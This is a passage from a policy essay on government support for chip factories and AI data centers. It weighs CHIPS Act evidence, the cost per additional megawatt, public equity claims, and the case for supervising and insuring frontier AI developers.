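Grants for chip factories may do better. Virginia's auditors found that the state's semiconductor grant fund was among the incentives with the highest returns. Governments choose which projects receive grants, but an exemption goes to every company that qualifies, including those that would have invested without it.

The evidence on the federal CHIPS Act is harder to interpret. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law, so the subsidy can't explain the original decision, though TSMC may have expected help. It expanded its plans after the law passed. In March 2025 it promised another $100 billion without a new grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Subsidies, tariff threats and American customers all gave TSMC reasons to build in the US, and with only a few large chipmakers to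 study, researchers can't easily separate their effects.

### Strategic value

None of these estimates includes the value of having frontier computing at home during a war, or of keeping a lead over China. Those benefits could justify a program that loses money for the treasury, but officials could also cite them to excuse any loss, as they can with China's guidance funds.

Governments could make claims about what public support adds easier to test by calculating the cost of each additional megawatt, meaning each megawatt that would not have been built without the support. Suppose a government spends $1 billion to support 1,000 megawatts of data centers, or $1 million per megawatt. If only 30 percent of that capacity is additional, the government pays about $3.3 million per additional megawatt. Officials can then ask whether a faster grid connection or a direct purchase of computing time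 would be cheaper.

They should also ask whether the government could use the capacity in an emergency. A sales tax exemption gives the government no computing time and no say over security, so the strategic value depends on the company's cooperation.

### What the public can claim in return

If investors do carry all the risk, they have a good argument for keeping the profit. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, called Sanders' plan for public ownership a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). A state that takes half of a successful company after paying for none of the failures will make investors less willing to fund the next company. DuPont's wartime contract fits this reasoning because the government covered every loss at Hanford and owned everything there.

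The argument is weaker where the public has already paid. In a January 2026 statement, Senator Warren objected to deals in which taxpayers "shoulder the risks while enriching company executives and investors" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A government could tie the public's return to the risk it takes on without acquiring a large shareholding. It could charge a fee for a guarantee, take warrants that remain valid after early repayment, or require a deposit large enough to cover a utility's costs.

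Public control doesn't depend on public investment in the same way. A city inspects restaurants without owning any, because bad food harms the customers. The reason to supervise frontier AI is likewise the harm a model could do to outsiders. That harm could exceed everything the developer owns. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so the public would bear the rest. Congress could require developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must, but private insurers would probably cap their coverage well below the cost of a catastrophe.
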